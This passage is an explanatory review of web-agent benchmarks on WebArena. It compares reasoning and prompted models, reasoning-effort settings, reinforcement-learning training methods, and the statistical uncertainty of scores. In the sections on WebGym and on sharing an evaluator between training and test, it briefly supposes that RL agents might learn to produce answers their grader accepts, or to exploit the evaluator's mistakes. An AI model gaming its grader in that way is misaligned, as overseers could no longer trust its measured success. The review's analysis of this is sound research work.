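| Shop | 12.8% | 15.0% | 18.4 | 21.7 |
| CMS | 14.8% | 17.0% | 15.2 | 20.9 |
| GitLab | 14.4% | 12.2% | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| Forum | 14.2% | 17.1% | 13.6 | 19.7 |

Across the four sites, o3 completed 99 of 655 tasks (15.1%) and GPT-4o completed 92 (14.0%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On three of the four sites, o3's successful runs also took more steps than GPT-4o's.

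This harness may have held o3 back. Its prompt shows the model only the previous action, as in the 2023 baseline, whereas the harness in Wei and colleagues' paper lists all earlier actions, and long reasoning can't make up for facts missing from the prompt. o3 leads GPT-4o by 25 points in one paper and by one point in the other. In an older comparison that ran both models in BrowserGym's GenericAgent, GPT-4o scored 31.4%, slightly ahead of the early reasoning model o1-mini at 28.6%.

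A newer reasoning model can also score lower than an older one. In the WebArena-Lite audit by Gan and colleagues, the original evaluator accepted at most 51 of GPT-5.5's 165 runs, while the table above implies 65 for o3. Both harnesses gave the model simplified HTML and used almost the same commands, but their prompts and memory differed. These scores are not good evidence that o3 is the stronger model.

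### The effect of a thinking format

Wei and colleagues' default prompt tells the model to think first, "as an internal monologue", then choose an action, and to put the two in separately marked parts of its reply. To see how much this thinking format matters, the researchers removed it from the prompt and reran three models.

| Model | Success without the format | Success with it | Tokens per reply | Steps per task |
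|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.2% | 6.1% | 139 → 142 | 6 → 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 8.5% | 43 → 39 | 7 → 11 |
| o4-mini | 15.9% | 36.9% | 56 → 57 | 5 → 10 |

With the format, o4-mini completed about 35 more tasks. Its replies stayed the same length, but it took twice as many steps.

The format's effect weakens the claim that reasoning ability explains the ranking of the models. OpenAI trained o4-mini to reason, yet without the format it scored slightly below Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model that presumably had the format. The format also changed o4-mini's score by almost four times the gap between the two Qwen models. If GPT-4o's 13.9% came from an earlier paper with a different prompt, it might be fairer to compare it with o4-mini's 15.9% without the format, and o4-mini's lead would shrink from 23 points to two.

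One likely explanation is that o4-mini stopped too early without the format. The January bestseller report takes seven steps, so an agent that averages five will often stop before it could finish a task of that length. The instruction to think may have helped the model detect that the task was unfinished, and it may also have reduced the number of replies that the harness couldn't interpret. Wei and colleagues don't report how often either problem occurred.

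The format could instead have worked by making o4-mini reason more. OpenAI's reasoning models do most of their reasoning in hidden text before they reply, and Wei and colleagues don't state whether their token counts include it. The counts probably cover only the visible text, because an average of 57 tokens leaves little room for long reasoning. In the prompt's own examples, the "thinking" is just a short label for the next element to use, such as the Reports section in the left sidebar. The format could still have lengthened the hidden reasoning, so the number of hidden tokens in each condition would help to show whether reasoning was the cause.

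The results for the two small models suggest that model ability still matters. Qwen2.5-3B went from 6 steps per task to 17 but completed only about five more tasks. More steps help little if a model can't choose good actions, and o4-mini used its extra steps much better. But o4-mini is stronger than a 3-billion-parameter model in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

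### Thinking longer or taking more steps

Wei and colleagues suggest that a web agent may gain more from extra steps than from longer replies. *Thinking vs. Doing* tests this idea directly. An agent's writing cost is roughly

tokens per task = steps × tokens per step

so a budget of 6,000 tokens could pay for ten steps of 600 tokens each, or twenty steps of 300.

Using the budget for longer thinking lets the agent reorganise information it already has, while using it for more steps can bring in new information. On the January task, the agent has to open the report to see January's figures, however long it thinks about the dashboard. Longer thinking is most useful when the page already contains what the agent needs but the right choice isn't obvious.

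The experiments used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, on 62 randomly chosen WebArena tasks with a limit of 30 steps. The agent called the model once per step and read both the accessibility tree and a labelled screenshot.

The model completed 23.8% of the tasks when it wrote a short reasoning trace before giving an action, compared with 14.8% when it gave only an action. A more elaborate prompt told it to summarise the page, keep a checklist, verify its entries, consider going back and weigh several possible actions. With this prompt it completed 23.3%, so the additional instructions brought no measurable improvement.

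The paper then compares three ways to spend more tokens without any training:

- Think again: before each action, a phrase such as "Wait, let me think deeper" makes the model continue its reasoning.
- Vote: the harness takes the most common of several proposed actions.
- Check again: when the agent tries to stop, the harness asks it to look at the page once more and either confirm its answer or continue.

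Prompting an agent to check again can lead it to take more steps. In one run, the agent stopped because the address book already showed the address from the task. When prompted to check again, it noticed that the task was to change the address and clicked the edit button. In another run, the agent decided that its estimate of a 30-minute drive seemed plausible and kept it without gathering new evidence.

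The table gives the results when the harness applied each method once, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Short reasoning only | 23.8% |
| Think again | 24.8% |
| Vote | 25.0% |
| Check again | 26.1% |
| Check again and think again | 26.3% |
| Check again and vote | 27.4% |

The paper's main comparison gives each method increasing amounts of compute and plots success against total tokens. Repeated checking raised the success rate to at least 28%. Longer thinking levelled off at about 26%, and voting used the most tokens and helped the least. For the same number of tokens, the agent succeeded more often by acting for longer than by thinking for longer.

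At the largest budgets, checking beat thinking by only one or two tasks out of 62, with each task worth 1.6 points, though averaging over three runs removes some of the noise. After too many checks, the agent sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and its results on the map tasks got worse. The paper concludes that prompting alone isn't enough and goes on to train an agent with reinforcement learning to use more steps.

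The comparison is also less informative about reasoning models than its title suggests. Gemma 3 isn't trained to reason at length, and telling it to "wait" is a crude substitute for that training. The extra thinking changed the agent's action only 15% of the time, usually by reordering the same subtasks, while a check before stopping changed it about 25% of the time. A model trained to reconsider its first idea might use the same tokens better. The experiment does show that forcing an ordinary model to think longer is a poor use of a fixed budget on these tasks.

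### Do larger step budgets help?

Wei and colleagues report that a higher step limit raised success rates for both prompted and trained agents. WebOperator's score also kept rising as its step limit increased, up to its highest limit of 20.

In the audit of GPT-5.5, going from 15 steps to 25 made almost no difference. Without a guide to the sites, the model's raw score fell from 49 tasks to 43, but after human review the drop was only one task. With the guide, the score rose by two tasks.

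A real fall in success rate from a larger step limit would be surprising. Unless the prompt mentions the limit, raising it from 15 to 25 changes only the runs that would have been cut off at 15 steps. It can still turn a few successes into failures. Gan and colleagues point out that more steps give an agent more chances to recover, but also more chances to loop or leave a correct state. They also caution against comparing the two limits directly.

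The results may differ because the value of an extra step depends on how the agent uses it. A budget of five steps is too short for many WebArena tasks, so almost any agent will benefit from ten. People needed about eight steps on average in Shahnovsky and Dror's recordings, and an agent that still hasn't finished after 15 has often gone wrong. In the strongest setting of the audit, endless scrolling was the most common cause of failure, and a larger budget doesn't fix that. GPT-5.5 would probably have gained more from a rule that detected the scrolling and made the agent try something else.

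### Reasoning effort within one model

Many model providers let users choose how much a model reasons, for example with a low, medium or high setting. Changing this setting is a cleaner test of reasoning than comparing two models, because everything else can stay the same. Comparing models in one harness can favour one company's models for reasons unrelated to reasoning. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that on Online-Mind2Web, Claude models scored higher in the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models scored higher in SeeAct.

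Kapoor and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort each. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 with no extended reasoning and with a high setting of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and o4-mini at low and high effort. In 21 of the 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark they tested, more effort gave equal or lower accuracy.

Higher effort raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations. The paper's abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the other 21 combinations include ties. If effort made no difference, accuracy would rise in about half of the combinations or slightly fewer, so the result is compatible with no overall effect and gives little reason to think that reasoning does harm. The combinations cover coding, science and customer service as well as web tasks. The web tasks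 use live websites or web search and come from Online-Mind2Web, AssistantBench and GAIA, not WebArena.

Judging by the logs, how an agent uses its effort may matter more than the amount. Kapoor and colleagues analysed runs on three benchmarks, including AssistantBench. Agents that explicitly verified a result, for example by comparing it with other search results, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These figures may exaggerate the effect of checking, since an agent is more likely to get as far as checking an answer when the task is easy. *Thinking vs. Doing* found a similar benefit from checking again.

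#### High effort only where a step needs it

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Ares*, tested reasoning effort on WebArena. They observe that some steps, such as opening a known address, require little thought, while others, such as finding the right path through a complicated site, may require a lot. Their system adds a small model, the router, which reads the task, the history and the current page and chooses low, medium or high effort for the agent's next step.

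To train the router, they needed to know how much effort each step requires:

1. They ran the agent at high effort several times on each training task and kept the shortest successful trajectory.
2. At every step of that trajectory, they had the agent choose an action three times at each effort level.
3. They labelled the step with the lowest level at which most of the attempts reproduced the original action, and discarded it if no level did.
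4. They trained the router to predict these labels, with a short explanation before each prediction.

They also explored reinforcement learning for the router, with a reward for completed tasks and a penalty for expensive effort levels.

Yang and colleagues tested the router on WebArena, the customer-service benchmark TAU-Bench and the research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus. Compared with using high effort at every step, the router cut reasoning tokens by up to 52.7%, with little loss in success rates. The largest reduction was on TAU-Bench, where the agent did slightly better with the router. Much of the high-effort reasoning therefore seems to have had little effect on the outcome.

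Low effort alone may not be enough. In the paper's opening example, the performance of an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b fell by nearly 20% when it used low effort throughout. Much of the benefit of reasoning seems to come from a few difficult steps, where a mistake can spoil the rest of the run. The router was also trained, so a user who simply picks the medium setting is unlikely to get the same result.

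#### A benchmark where more effort helped

Some agents complete more tasks when they reason more. *MCPMark* (2025) tests agents that work with services such as GitHub and the note-taking program Notion, mostly through structured commands. GPT-5 completed 46.9% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 52.6% at medium. The smaller GPT-5-mini completed 8.3% at low effort and 30.3% at high. Between low and high effort, GPT-5 rose from 27.2% to 50.0% on the GitHub tasks and from 36.6% to 44.6% on the Notion tasks.

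These results may differ from Kapoor and colleagues' partly because GPT-5 wasn't among the four models whose reasoning effort they varied. It may also matter whether the agent works through structured commands or a browser. A single command can return a complete list of issues or change several fields at once, so the agent has more to reason about and a badly planned command can do more harm. In a browser, the same job may take a dozen clicks, and the information the agent needs is often on a page it hasn't opened yet. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving one model the same GitLab tasks through both commands and a browser, at several levels of effort.

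## What does reinforcement learning add?

Reinforcement learning has produced large gains for small models on WebArena. On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, it raised the success rates of models already trained on recorded trajectories by another 14 to 26 percentage points. Some of these models have only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the best of them scored slightly above OpenAI's much larger o3. However, these small models were trained on the same websites that the test uses, and o3 was not.

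### Imitation first, then practice

WebAgent-R1 follows the usual training sequence, starting with behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded successes. The recordings came with WebArena-Lite, whose developers wrote scripts that solve common kinds of task on each site and ran them on 1,186 tasks. Wei and colleagues report 9,460 trajectories, but this is probably the number of steps, since it would otherwise mean about eight trajectories per task.

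For each recorded step, the training algorithm reduces the loss

L = −log π(a | h)

where h is the history up to that step, a is the recorded action, and π(a | h) is the probability that the model gives to this action. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The model learns the command format and the common routes through each site. However, the recordings contain few mistakes, so it has little chance to learn how to recover from one.

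The second stage is reinforcement learning on the 647 WebArena tasks outside the test set. The agent attempts each task several times in separate browser sessions that start from the same page. When an attempt ends, WebArena's evaluator gives it a reward of 1 or 0. To save memory, the harness replaces earlier pages in the prompt with a short placeholder but keeps all earlier actions.

### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

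WebAgent-R1 uses a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. The advantage of an attempt is

A = (r − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. The algorithm makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the January bestseller question and one succeeds. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. The successful attempt gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38.

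| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success has a strong effect. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the task, however close any failed attempts came. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports a related limit in practice, finding that this kind of training did not help a small web agent on tasks it had already learned to solve.

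Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the agent opened the right report but misread the third product, the algorithm makes both the correct clicks and the mistake less likely. This evens out only over many attempts, because correct clicks appear more often in successes than in failures. A false positive is most harmful when it is the only "success" in a group, because the algorithm then strongly reinforces a wrong answer.

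Attempts can also interfere with each other. *WEBSERV* (2025), which presents a web environment for training agents, criticises WebAgent-R1 for letting several attempts use the same web server, because this can make training unstable. For example, if one attempt adds a member to a GitLab project, that person may already be there when another attempt tries to add them.

### Results of WebAgent-R1

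The clearest result is for Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model. It completed 6.1% of WebArena-Lite tasks with prompting alone, 20.0% after behaviour cloning and 33.9% after RL. RL raised the number of completed tasks from 33 to 56, too large a change to attribute to chance in the choice of tasks.

The gain varied by site. Judging by the percentages, the model completed 11 more tasks on GitLab, nine more in the CMS and six more in the shop. It did no better on the map and completed three fewer tasks on the forum.

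Llama 3.1 8B has the higher score after RL, 44.8%, compared with 20.6% after cloning and 8.5% with prompting. These three scores probably don't come from successive stages of one training run. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues explain that they started the Llama run from a model released by the developers of WebRL, an earlier RL agent, to account for the extra training tasks that WebRL had used. The project description on Ecosyste.ms' *WebRL* page links to finished WebRL models, including one based on Llama 3.1 8B.

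If Wei and colleagues used that model, their training started at about 42.4%, WebRL's published score, and added only about four solved tasks. The rise from 20.6% to 44.8% would still be due to RL, but mostly to WebRL's training. The Qwen result is therefore better evidence for WebAgent-R1's method.

### WebRL's new tasks and learned reward

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WEBRL*, also start with behaviour cloning on the WebArena-Lite recordings. They considered the roughly 1,000 recorded tasks too few to train a strong agent, so WebRL creates more. Training runs in eight phases, each with the following steps:

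1. A language model writes variations of tasks that the agent failed in the previous phase.
2. A critic, a second trained model, estimates the agent's chance of success on each new task. WebRL keeps only tasks with an estimate between 5% and 75%.
3. GPT-4o removes tasks that the sites don't support.
4. The agent attempts the remaining tasks, and the training algorithm updates it.

Some of the new tasks are easier or clearer than the ones the agent failed. For example, one repeats a question about order quantities in the bestsellers report but adds an explicit instruction to use a yearly interval. Others are harder. This gradual progression, called a curriculum, keeps most of the practice on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds.

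The new tasks have no WebArena evaluator, so Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to provide WebRL's rewards. Given the task, the list of actions and the final page, it outputs "YES" or "NO" for whether the agent succeeded. Its outputs matched WebArena's evaluator on 80.8% of attempts at the test tasks and human labels on 79.4% of 100 other attempts. Three judges based on GPT-4 models matched the same labels only 70% to 73% of the time. The agent improved a great deal even though about one in five of WebRL's rewards may be wrong.

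WebRL also assigns credit differently. Its critic estimates the chance of success, V, before and after every step, and the advantage of an intermediate step is

A = 0.5 × (V_after − V_before) + 0.5 × (r − V_before)

where r is the final reward. Suppose that opening the Reports menu raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.5. If the attempt succeeds, the click gets 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = +0.45. If it fails, the click gets 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05. A good step in a failed attempt thus receives almost no penalty, provided the critic's estimates are accurate.

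The table compares WebRL with cloning and with WebAgent-R1. All figures are success rates on WebArena-Lite.

| Model | RL method | Prompted | Cloned | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | WebAgent-R1 | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WebAgent-R1 | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WebRL | 4.8% | 20.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | WebRL | 6.1% | 22.4% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | WebRL | 12.7% | 23.0% | 49.1% |

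After cloning alone, the 3-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models scored within three points of each other. After RL they were 15 points apart, although the RL methods differed. Within WebRL, the larger Llama gained 26.1 points from RL and the smaller one 21.8. Larger models may therefore benefit more from RL, but not much more from cloning the same recordings.

The choice of RL method also matters. Starting from the same cloned Llama 3.1 8B, Qi and colleagues reached only 23.0% by imitating the agent's successful attempts, and 30.3% with DigiRL, an earlier method that trains the agent on a fixed set of tasks.

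The WebRL paper also tests the system with parts removed. One part limits how far the model can change within a phase. Another, the replay buffer, mixes in successful attempts from earlier phases so that the model doesn't forget them. With both removed, the agent finished at 20.0%, slightly below its score before RL. Without the new tasks, it kept improving, but more slowly, and finished at least eight points below the full system.

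#### What changed in the agents' behaviour

Qi and colleagues observed that cloned models often scrolled down repeatedly when they had to read a table in the CMS. WebRL's agent got stuck in such loops less often. It also learned to change unsuccessful searches. When "Pharmacy near CMU within a 20-minute walking distance" found nothing useful, it searched for "Pharmacy near CMU".

Trial and error can discourage scrolling because attempts that only scroll end with a reward of 0, whereas imitation only teaches the model to copy the scrolling in the recordings. Even much stronger models could benefit from this, since GPT-5.5 often got stuck scrolling in the audit by Gan and colleagues.

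### Is behaviour cloning necessary?

Wei and colleagues tested RL without behavior cloning on Qwen2.5-3B. The model's success rate started at 6.1% and fell slightly during training. It often wrote incomplete commands, such as a click without a target, so it rarely earned a reward. Most groups of attempts presumably contained only failures and so gave the model nothing to learn from.

Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on a larger scale in *MAG*, a benchmark in which an agent completes WebArena tasks from screenshots and also writes instructions for a human user. They first trained Qwen3.5 9B to imitate recorded trajectories. The share of steps with a valid command rose from 19% to 97%, but the success rate fell from 8.0% to 6.9% because the model learned to declare tasks finished too early. Ten attempts at ordinary GRPO training then brought no lasting gain.

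The cloned model never solved 149 of the 174 test tasks in six attempts at each. If the training tasks were similar, about 86% of groups of six attempts gave no training signal. The average success rate of a single attempt was 4.9%, which would have left only about 74% of groups without a success if every task had been equally difficult. The actual share was higher because the successes were concentrated on a few easy tasks.

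To solve this, they ran a stronger model, GPT-5.5, on the training tasks and saved its successful trajectories, which covered 139 of the 407 tasks. On those tasks, each group contained six attempts by the small model and one or two successful ones by GPT-5.5. If all six small-model attempts fail and the group includes two GPT-5.5 successes, the mean reward is 0.25 and each success gets an advantage of +0.75 (this version doesn't divide by the standard deviation). After ten rounds, the success rate had risen from 6.9% to 13.2%.

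The trained model also solved more tasks when given six tries (21.3%, up from 14.4%), so it had learned to solve some new tasks as well as becoming more consistent on those it could already solve sometimes. But part of this new ability may come from imitating GPT-5.5, since the borrowed trajectories work much like extra demonstrations.

Models that start out stronger don't seem to need cloning. The agents in *Thinking vs. Doing* and WebGym, described below, began RL as general-purpose models that already completed about 18% and 26% of their respective test tasks, and RL improved them without a cloning stage. An agent probably needs to succeed sometimes before RL begins, and cloning is one way to achieve that. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains small agents on live websites, also uses a short cloning stage for this reason.

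#### Cloning with long reasoning

Wei and colleagues also tried to combine reasoning with RL. They showed QwQ-32B the recorded actions and had it write a long explanation for each, as if it were choosing the action at that moment. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate both the explanations and the actions.

| Recordings used for cloning | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with short notes | 20.0% | 33.9% |
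| With long reasoning | 24.5% | 30.3% |

The long reasoning gave the model a better start but a lower final score. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model had learned fixed patterns of reasoning and therefore explored less during RL. This is plausible, but the final difference is only six tasks, and they report one training run of each kind. QwQ's explanations may also have been poor examples of how to choose an action, because QwQ already had the right action when it wrote them, whereas an agent on a new page has to find it.

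The experiment does not show that reasoning models are bad candidates for RL, because it used a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate another model's reasoning. A true reasoning model has learned to reason through its own successes and failures.

### A step limit that grows during training

The RL agent in *Thinking vs. Doing* trains with a step limit that rises from 10 to 20 and then 30. In small trials with fixed limits, an agent limited to five steps learned quickly but then got worse, and it often stopped too early even when the test allowed more steps. An agent with 20 steps learned slowly. At first it went back or tried random links more often, because some attempts that did so happened to succeed.

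The growing limit is meant to avoid both problems. The agent learns short, direct routes first, then gets time to explore on harder tasks. The training rule is simpler than WebAgent-R1's because the agent learns to imitate only its own successful attempts.

The main experiment trained Gemma 3 12B on about 11,000 tasks that language models had written for the WebArena sites. A larger Gemma model judged the attempts during training, but WebArena's own evaluators scored the final test on all 812 tasks.

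| Training of Gemma 3 12B | Success rate on WebArena |
|---|---|
| None | 18.3% |
| RL with 30 steps throughout | 19.0% |
| RL with 10 steps throughout | 23.8% |
| RL with a growing limit | 26.1% |

Training with the growing limit raised the untrained model's score by 7.8 points, or about 63 tasks. That is only 2.3 points more than training with the fixed limit of ten steps, a difference that could be due to chance. It is clearer that the 30-step limit failed. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, separately trained agents ranked in the same order, scoring 45.2% with 30 steps throughout, 59.1% with ten and 64.8% with the growing limit.

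As the WebVoyager agent learned to take more steps, it wrote less reasoning at each one, although it was not rewarded for shorter reasoning. It also went back to earlier pages and started new searches more often. This helped on recipe sites, where the agent has to compare many pages, but on GitHub it sometimes left for a search engine when the site's own filters would have been faster.

### RL and reasoning compared on unfamiliar sites

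*WebGym* (2026) offers a closer comparison between a reasoning model and an RL agent than the WebArena studies do. WebGym is a large collection of training tasks on live websites, and its test tasks use websites that don't appear in training. The paper compares two 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, an ordinary "instruct" model and a "thinking" model trained to reason. Every agent in the table had the same style of prompt, which told the model to keep a written memory.

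| Model | RL on WebGym | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | no | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | no | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | no | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | no | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | yes | 42.9% |

The thinking model scored only two points above the instruct model, while RL added 16.7 points. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 13 points above GPT-5. Like the agent in *Thinking vs. Doing*, it learned only from its own successes. Since the test websites were new, the gain can't come from memorising their menus or contents.

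The 42.9% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the agent's best test-set score during training. A model chosen without looking at the test results might have scored lower. The researchers didn't train the thinking model with RL, so the table doesn't show whether combining the two kinds of training would improve the score further. A language model graded the attempts against a list of criteria, and RL may have taught the agent to write answers that such a grader accepts.

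*WebGym*'s other experiments help explain the result. Removing half of the website categories from training lowered the agent's peak from 34.5% to 31.0%. Shorter step limits raised the peak from 38.2% to 42.9%. This matches the finding in *Thinking vs. Doing* that long attempts can be a poor way to train, even though agents sometimes need many steps in the test.

### RL agents from 2026

MiRA, from Google DeepMind, achieved one of the highest RL scores on WebArena-Lite in 2026. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) used it to raise Gemma 3 12B's score from 6.4% to 43.0%, though part of that gain came from an initial cloning stage.

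MiRA tries to solve the problem that a single reward at the end says little about individual steps. It divides each task into subgoals, such as finding a repository, opening its clone menu and choosing the right option. A model learns to estimate progress, P, as a number between 0 and 1, and each step receives

r' = r + α × (P_after − P_before)

where r is the ordinary reward and α sets the weight of the progress term. A click that raises the estimated progress from 0.33 to 0.50 earns 0.17α immediately. An agent can't collect much extra reward by moving back and forth, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way forward.

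MiRA's score is one task higher than WebRL's published score of 42.4% with Llama 3.1 8B. The lead is 4.6 points in the comparison by Wang, Gooding and colleagues, who give WebRL a score of 38.4%. WebAgent-R1 (44.8%, 2025) and WebRL's largest model (49.1%, 2024) both scored higher than MiRA. Progress on this test has therefore been slow among agents trained with RL on web tasks, partly because researchers still mostly train small models, while prompted agents benefit from every new model that the large companies release.

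Some 2026 results come from tasks that the agent had already practised. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-32B on the wording of the WebArena test tasks, with a language model as the judge and no access to the reference answers. The success rate rose from 27.4% to 38.1% with five attempts per task, and by about eight points with one attempt. Roughly two fifths of the five-attempt gain came from map tasks, of which the model had completed only 8.2% before training.

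This shows that an agent can improve on a known list of tasks without anyone supplying the answers. It doesn't measure how well the agent would handle other tasks, even on the same sites. The RL model isn't part of OpAgent, so OpAgent's 71.6% score isn't evidence that RL helps on web tasks.

### Training and testing on the same sites

WebAgent-R1's best model scored 44.8% on WebArena-Lite, while o3 scored 39.4% with prompting alone. The difference is nine tasks, and two equally good agents would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in three. It is still impressive that an 8-billion-parameter model can match o3, although it was trained on web tasks with reinforcement learning and o3 was only prompted.

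The 165 test tasks and the 647 training tasks come from the same benchmark and use the same shop products, GitLab projects and CMS menus. During training, the RL agent could learn that the bestseller report is under "Reports", what date format that report accepts and which forum names exist. o3 had to work this out during the test. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an agent that learns from a stored memory without changing its weights. It compares this agent with WebRL only on WebArena-Lite because WebRL had trained on the remaining WebArena tasks.

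Many test tasks also resemble training tasks, because an agent can train on one version of a template and be tested on another. Gan, Wei and colleagues found that 159 of the 174 test tasks in MAG, whose tasks also come from WebArena, shared a template with a training task. The overlap in WebArena-Lite is probably high too, unless its developers kept whole templates out of the training set.

In MAG, the RL agent completed 13.8% of the tasks with familiar templates and one of the 15 with new templates. The cloned model had also completed one of those 15 before RL. GPT-5.5, which had no training on these tasks, completed 36.5% of the tasks with familiar templates and seven of the 15 with new ones. This fits the idea that RL mainly helped with familiar kinds of task, but the sample is far too small to show that the agent's skills don't transfer to new templates. Even at a success rate of 13.8%,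 it would complete only about two of 15 tasks on average.

#### The same evaluator for practice and test

WebAgent-R1 has another advantage over o3 because its training rewards came from the same rules used to score the test. Part of its gain could therefore come from learning which answer formats the evaluator accepts and which mistakes the evaluator makes.

WebRL's reward model reduces this overlap only partly, because Qi and colleagues trained it on labels from WebArena's reward functions. The agent in *Thinking vs. Doing* is a better test because its rewards came from a prompted language model, which agreed with WebArena's evaluator 88.9% of the time. It still gained 7.8 points under the original evaluator, so an agent can improve substantially without training on the exact rules later used to evaluate it. WebAgent-R1 gained more, but the two studies used different models, tasks and training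 methods, so it is unknown how much of its gain depends on those rules.

#### The case for learning a site

This kind of training is meant to teach an agent how a site works. A company that wants an agent to run reports in its own Magento shop doesn't need it to do well on software it wasn't trained on. From this point of view, practising on the test sites is realistic preparation, and the 647 training tasks reasonably imitate past work.

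Prompted agents often get similar help in another form, such as ColorBrowserAgent's human-written tips. An RL agent stores such knowledge in its weights, so it can use a short prompt and a small model, which makes each run cheaper. Wei and colleagues trained their models on a single machine with eight GPUs. For a company with thousands of similar tasks a day, a small trained model could make sense even if a large prompted model scored somewhat higher.

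This argument justifies training on the sites but not every use of the resulting score. Someone who wants to know which agent will do better on the company's own shop should compare the RL agent with a prompted agent that has also received instructions for that shop. Comparing the RL agent with an unprepared o3 tests only whether practice can make up for a much smaller model.

The argument also assumes that the company can provide the same training conditions. WebAgent-R1 needed a copy of each site where mistakes did no harm, hundreds of tasks, and a program to check every result. WebRL can write its own tasks and judge attempts at them with a learned model, but Qi and colleagues needed tasks with working checks to train that model. For many companies, writing a page of tips for a prompted agent would be much easier.

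## Can a difference in score be credited to the kind of agent?

A difference in score usually can't be credited to the kind of agent. Many differences between WebArena scores are small enough to be luck, and most of the large ones come from comparisons in which the model, harness or evaluator changed along with the kind of agent. Tests that change one thing at a time give better evidence, but few include enough tasks to detect a gain of three to six percentage points, the usual gain from an additional prompt.

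### How much luck is in a score?

A success rate p on n tasks has a standard error of

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

WebAgent-R1's best score is 44.8% on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, which has a standard error of √(0.448 × 0.552 / 165) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from 37% to 52%. The calculation treats the 165 tasks as a random sample of many similar ones, because readers usually want to know how an agent would do on such tasks in general.

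The difference between two agents' scores is less certain than either score because chance affects both. Its standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). WebAgent-R1 completed 74 tasks and WebRL completed 70, a difference of 2.4 points with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% interval is roughly −8 to +13 points, so either agent could be better. By contrast, RL raised Qwen2.5-3B from 33 to 56 completed tasks, a gain with an interval of about 4 to 23 points.

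The table applies the formula to sets of tasks of different sizes, for success rates near 50%.

| Tasks | Example | Standard error of one score | 95% margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Forum tasks in WebArena-Lite | 11.5 points | ±32 points |
| 45 | Shop tasks in WebArena-Lite | 7.5 points | ±21 points |
| 165 | WebArena-Lite | 3.9 points | ±11 points |
| 300 | WebArena-Pro | 2.9 points | ±8 points |
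| 812 | WebArena | 1.8 points | ±5 points |

Scores for single sites are very weak evidence. In Wei and colleagues' results, WebAgent-R1 completed 20 shop tasks to WebRL's 14, but only 9 forum tasks to WebRL's 12. Either gap could easily be due to chance, and a single forum task changes the forum score by 5.3 points. Comparing five sites also makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance. If two agents were equally good on every site, there would be about a 23% chance of a "significant" difference on at least one of them at the usual 5% level.

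#### Tasks from the same template

The formula assumes that each task gives separate information, but WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates. An agent that can't find the bestseller report will probably fail several versions of the same question. A common correction multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of tasks per template, about 3.4 on average, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a template. If ρ were 0.5, the standard error would grow by half. An agent with a score near 70% would then have a standard error of 2.4 points instead of 1.6. If every template were all success or all failure, the 812 tasks would contain about as much information as 241. The true correlation depends on the agent and is probably well below 1, since even tasks from one template can differ a lot in length.

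ServiceNow's WebArena-Verified computes the success rate within each template, then reports the average of those rates with a 95% interval. If an agent completes all five tasks from one template and fails the only task from another, its ordinary success rate is 5/6, or 83%, but its template average is 50%. Averaging over templates keeps one large template from dominating the result, but it measures something slightly different from the ordinary success rate, so the two don't belong in the same ranking.

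#### Repeating the same run

An agent can score differently on the same tasks from one run to the next because language models choose their output partly at random, and a different first click can lead to a different result. Most of the experiments described so far ran each agent once, so their published scores don't show how much the scores vary between runs.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports five runs on WebArena, with an average success rate of 68.0%. The model completed 71.7% of tasks at least once when given two attempts at each, and 74.0% when given five.

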